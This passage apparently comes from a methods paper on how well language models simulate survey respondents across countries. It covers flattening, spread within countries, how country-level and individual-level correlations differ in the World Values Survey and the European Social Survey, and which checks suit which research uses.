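Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, which makes the loss larger relative to the typical error. On the World Values Survey questions, the loss would be a distance of roughly 0.15, about three tenths of the typical error of 0.48. GlobalOpinionQA's similarity score should therefore be more sensitive to flattening than a score based on the divergence, though it still can't separate flattening from other errors.

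CDP does not measure which way a country differs from the average, as the swapped countries show, so Chae and colleagues suggest also checking the order of countries. The DeepPersona-inspired method drew traits such as religion and political leaning from the same list for every country, which may explain much of its flattening. Six questions are a narrow basis for conclusions about culture.

Sampling adds a small upward bias to CD, because samples of 300 respondents per country would differ by chance even if a model treated all countries alike. This would add nearly 0.002 to CD, or about 8 per cent of the human value, by the approximation used earlier for sampled answers. For the methods with CDP around 15 per cent, up to half of the remaining difference between countries could be due to chance.

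### Spread within each country

A model can exaggerate the differences between countries while making the people within each one too similar. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured the spread within each country by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers to the same question. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones. The test used six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries, with a short description of each respondent's age, values, trust and religion.

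The answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the spread of human answers. After the first stage of instruction tuning, this ratio fell to 0.59, while the share of individual answers the model predicted correctly rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Extra training on survey answers produced the most accurate model, which was right 57.9 per cent of the time. Its answers had half the human spread overall, but only 11 per cent of it for Nigeria, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for the Western, rich and democratic countries in the study. Sampling at temperatures up to 1 didn't restore the spread.

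Narrowing the range of answers in this way can raise a model's accuracy. Always giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models, even though the answers would not have varied within a country. A researcher who chooses a simulator by its accuracy on individuals may therefore choose one that leaves out most of the disagreement.

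### Country averages and individual people

Wang's simulation of the European Social Survey shows that a model can partly reproduce differences between countries but barely reproduce those between individuals within a country. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones across 30 countries. The median correlation for the better of the two models was 0.44, while its median correlation for individuals within a country was close to zero.

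When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between countries was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and longer descriptions did not consistently improve it. The correlation for individuals stayed near zero throughout.

Errors in individual answers can cancel, so an average can be right even when many of the answers behind it are wrong. If a model predicts that Finns trust the police and adds random noise to each person's answer, the average over 685 Finns will be high, as it should be, but the answers will not show which Finns distrust the police.

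The model did not do best with individuals in the countries whose average answers it matched well. Switzerland scored 0.91 for average answers across all 42 questions and 0.014 for individuals, while Israel scored 0.75 and 0.077. The two measures ranked 232 of the 435 pairs of countries in opposite orders.

Even the match between countries was modest compared with simple alternatives. Averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours gave a median correlation of 0.55 and a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model's error was 0.180. The model's ranking of countries was therefore more useful than its estimates of their opinions, and a researcher with survey data from neighbouring countries had little reason to use the model.

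Wang also shows how pooling can hide a weak result. Pooling all countries and questions into one calculation raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.82. Much of the increase comes from the questions' scales, since answers on a 0 to 10 scale average higher than those on a 1 to 4 scale for both people and models.

### Which uses depend on these patterns

The additional checks depend on what the model's answers are meant to stand for:

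| Use | What to check besides the question-level score |
|---|---|
| Simulated respondents | Correlations between answers, reliability, spread within groups and match to individuals |
| Comparison of simulated countries | CDP, and the order of countries on each question |
| Prediction of one population's answers to one question | Neither correlations nor differences between countries |
| Description of what one model tells its users | Neither correlations nor differences between countries |

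Correlations between a person's answers matter most when researchers use simulated respondents to find out who holds which combination of views, or to test whether several questions measure the same attitude. Excess consistency would make a weak questionnaire look coherent. These correlations matter less when researchers compare countries, but flattening could hide a real disagreement between two publics.

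None of this affects a study of the positions that one model expresses by default. The model's users are separate people in separate conversations, so there is no simulated person whose answers have to fit together. Differences between countries matter only if the product adapts its answers to the user's country.

The available data also limit which checks are possible. GlobalOpinionQA contains only the percentage of each country's respondents who chose each answer, which is enough to calculate CDP but not correlations between answers. Correlations require individual responses, which the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey make available to researchers.
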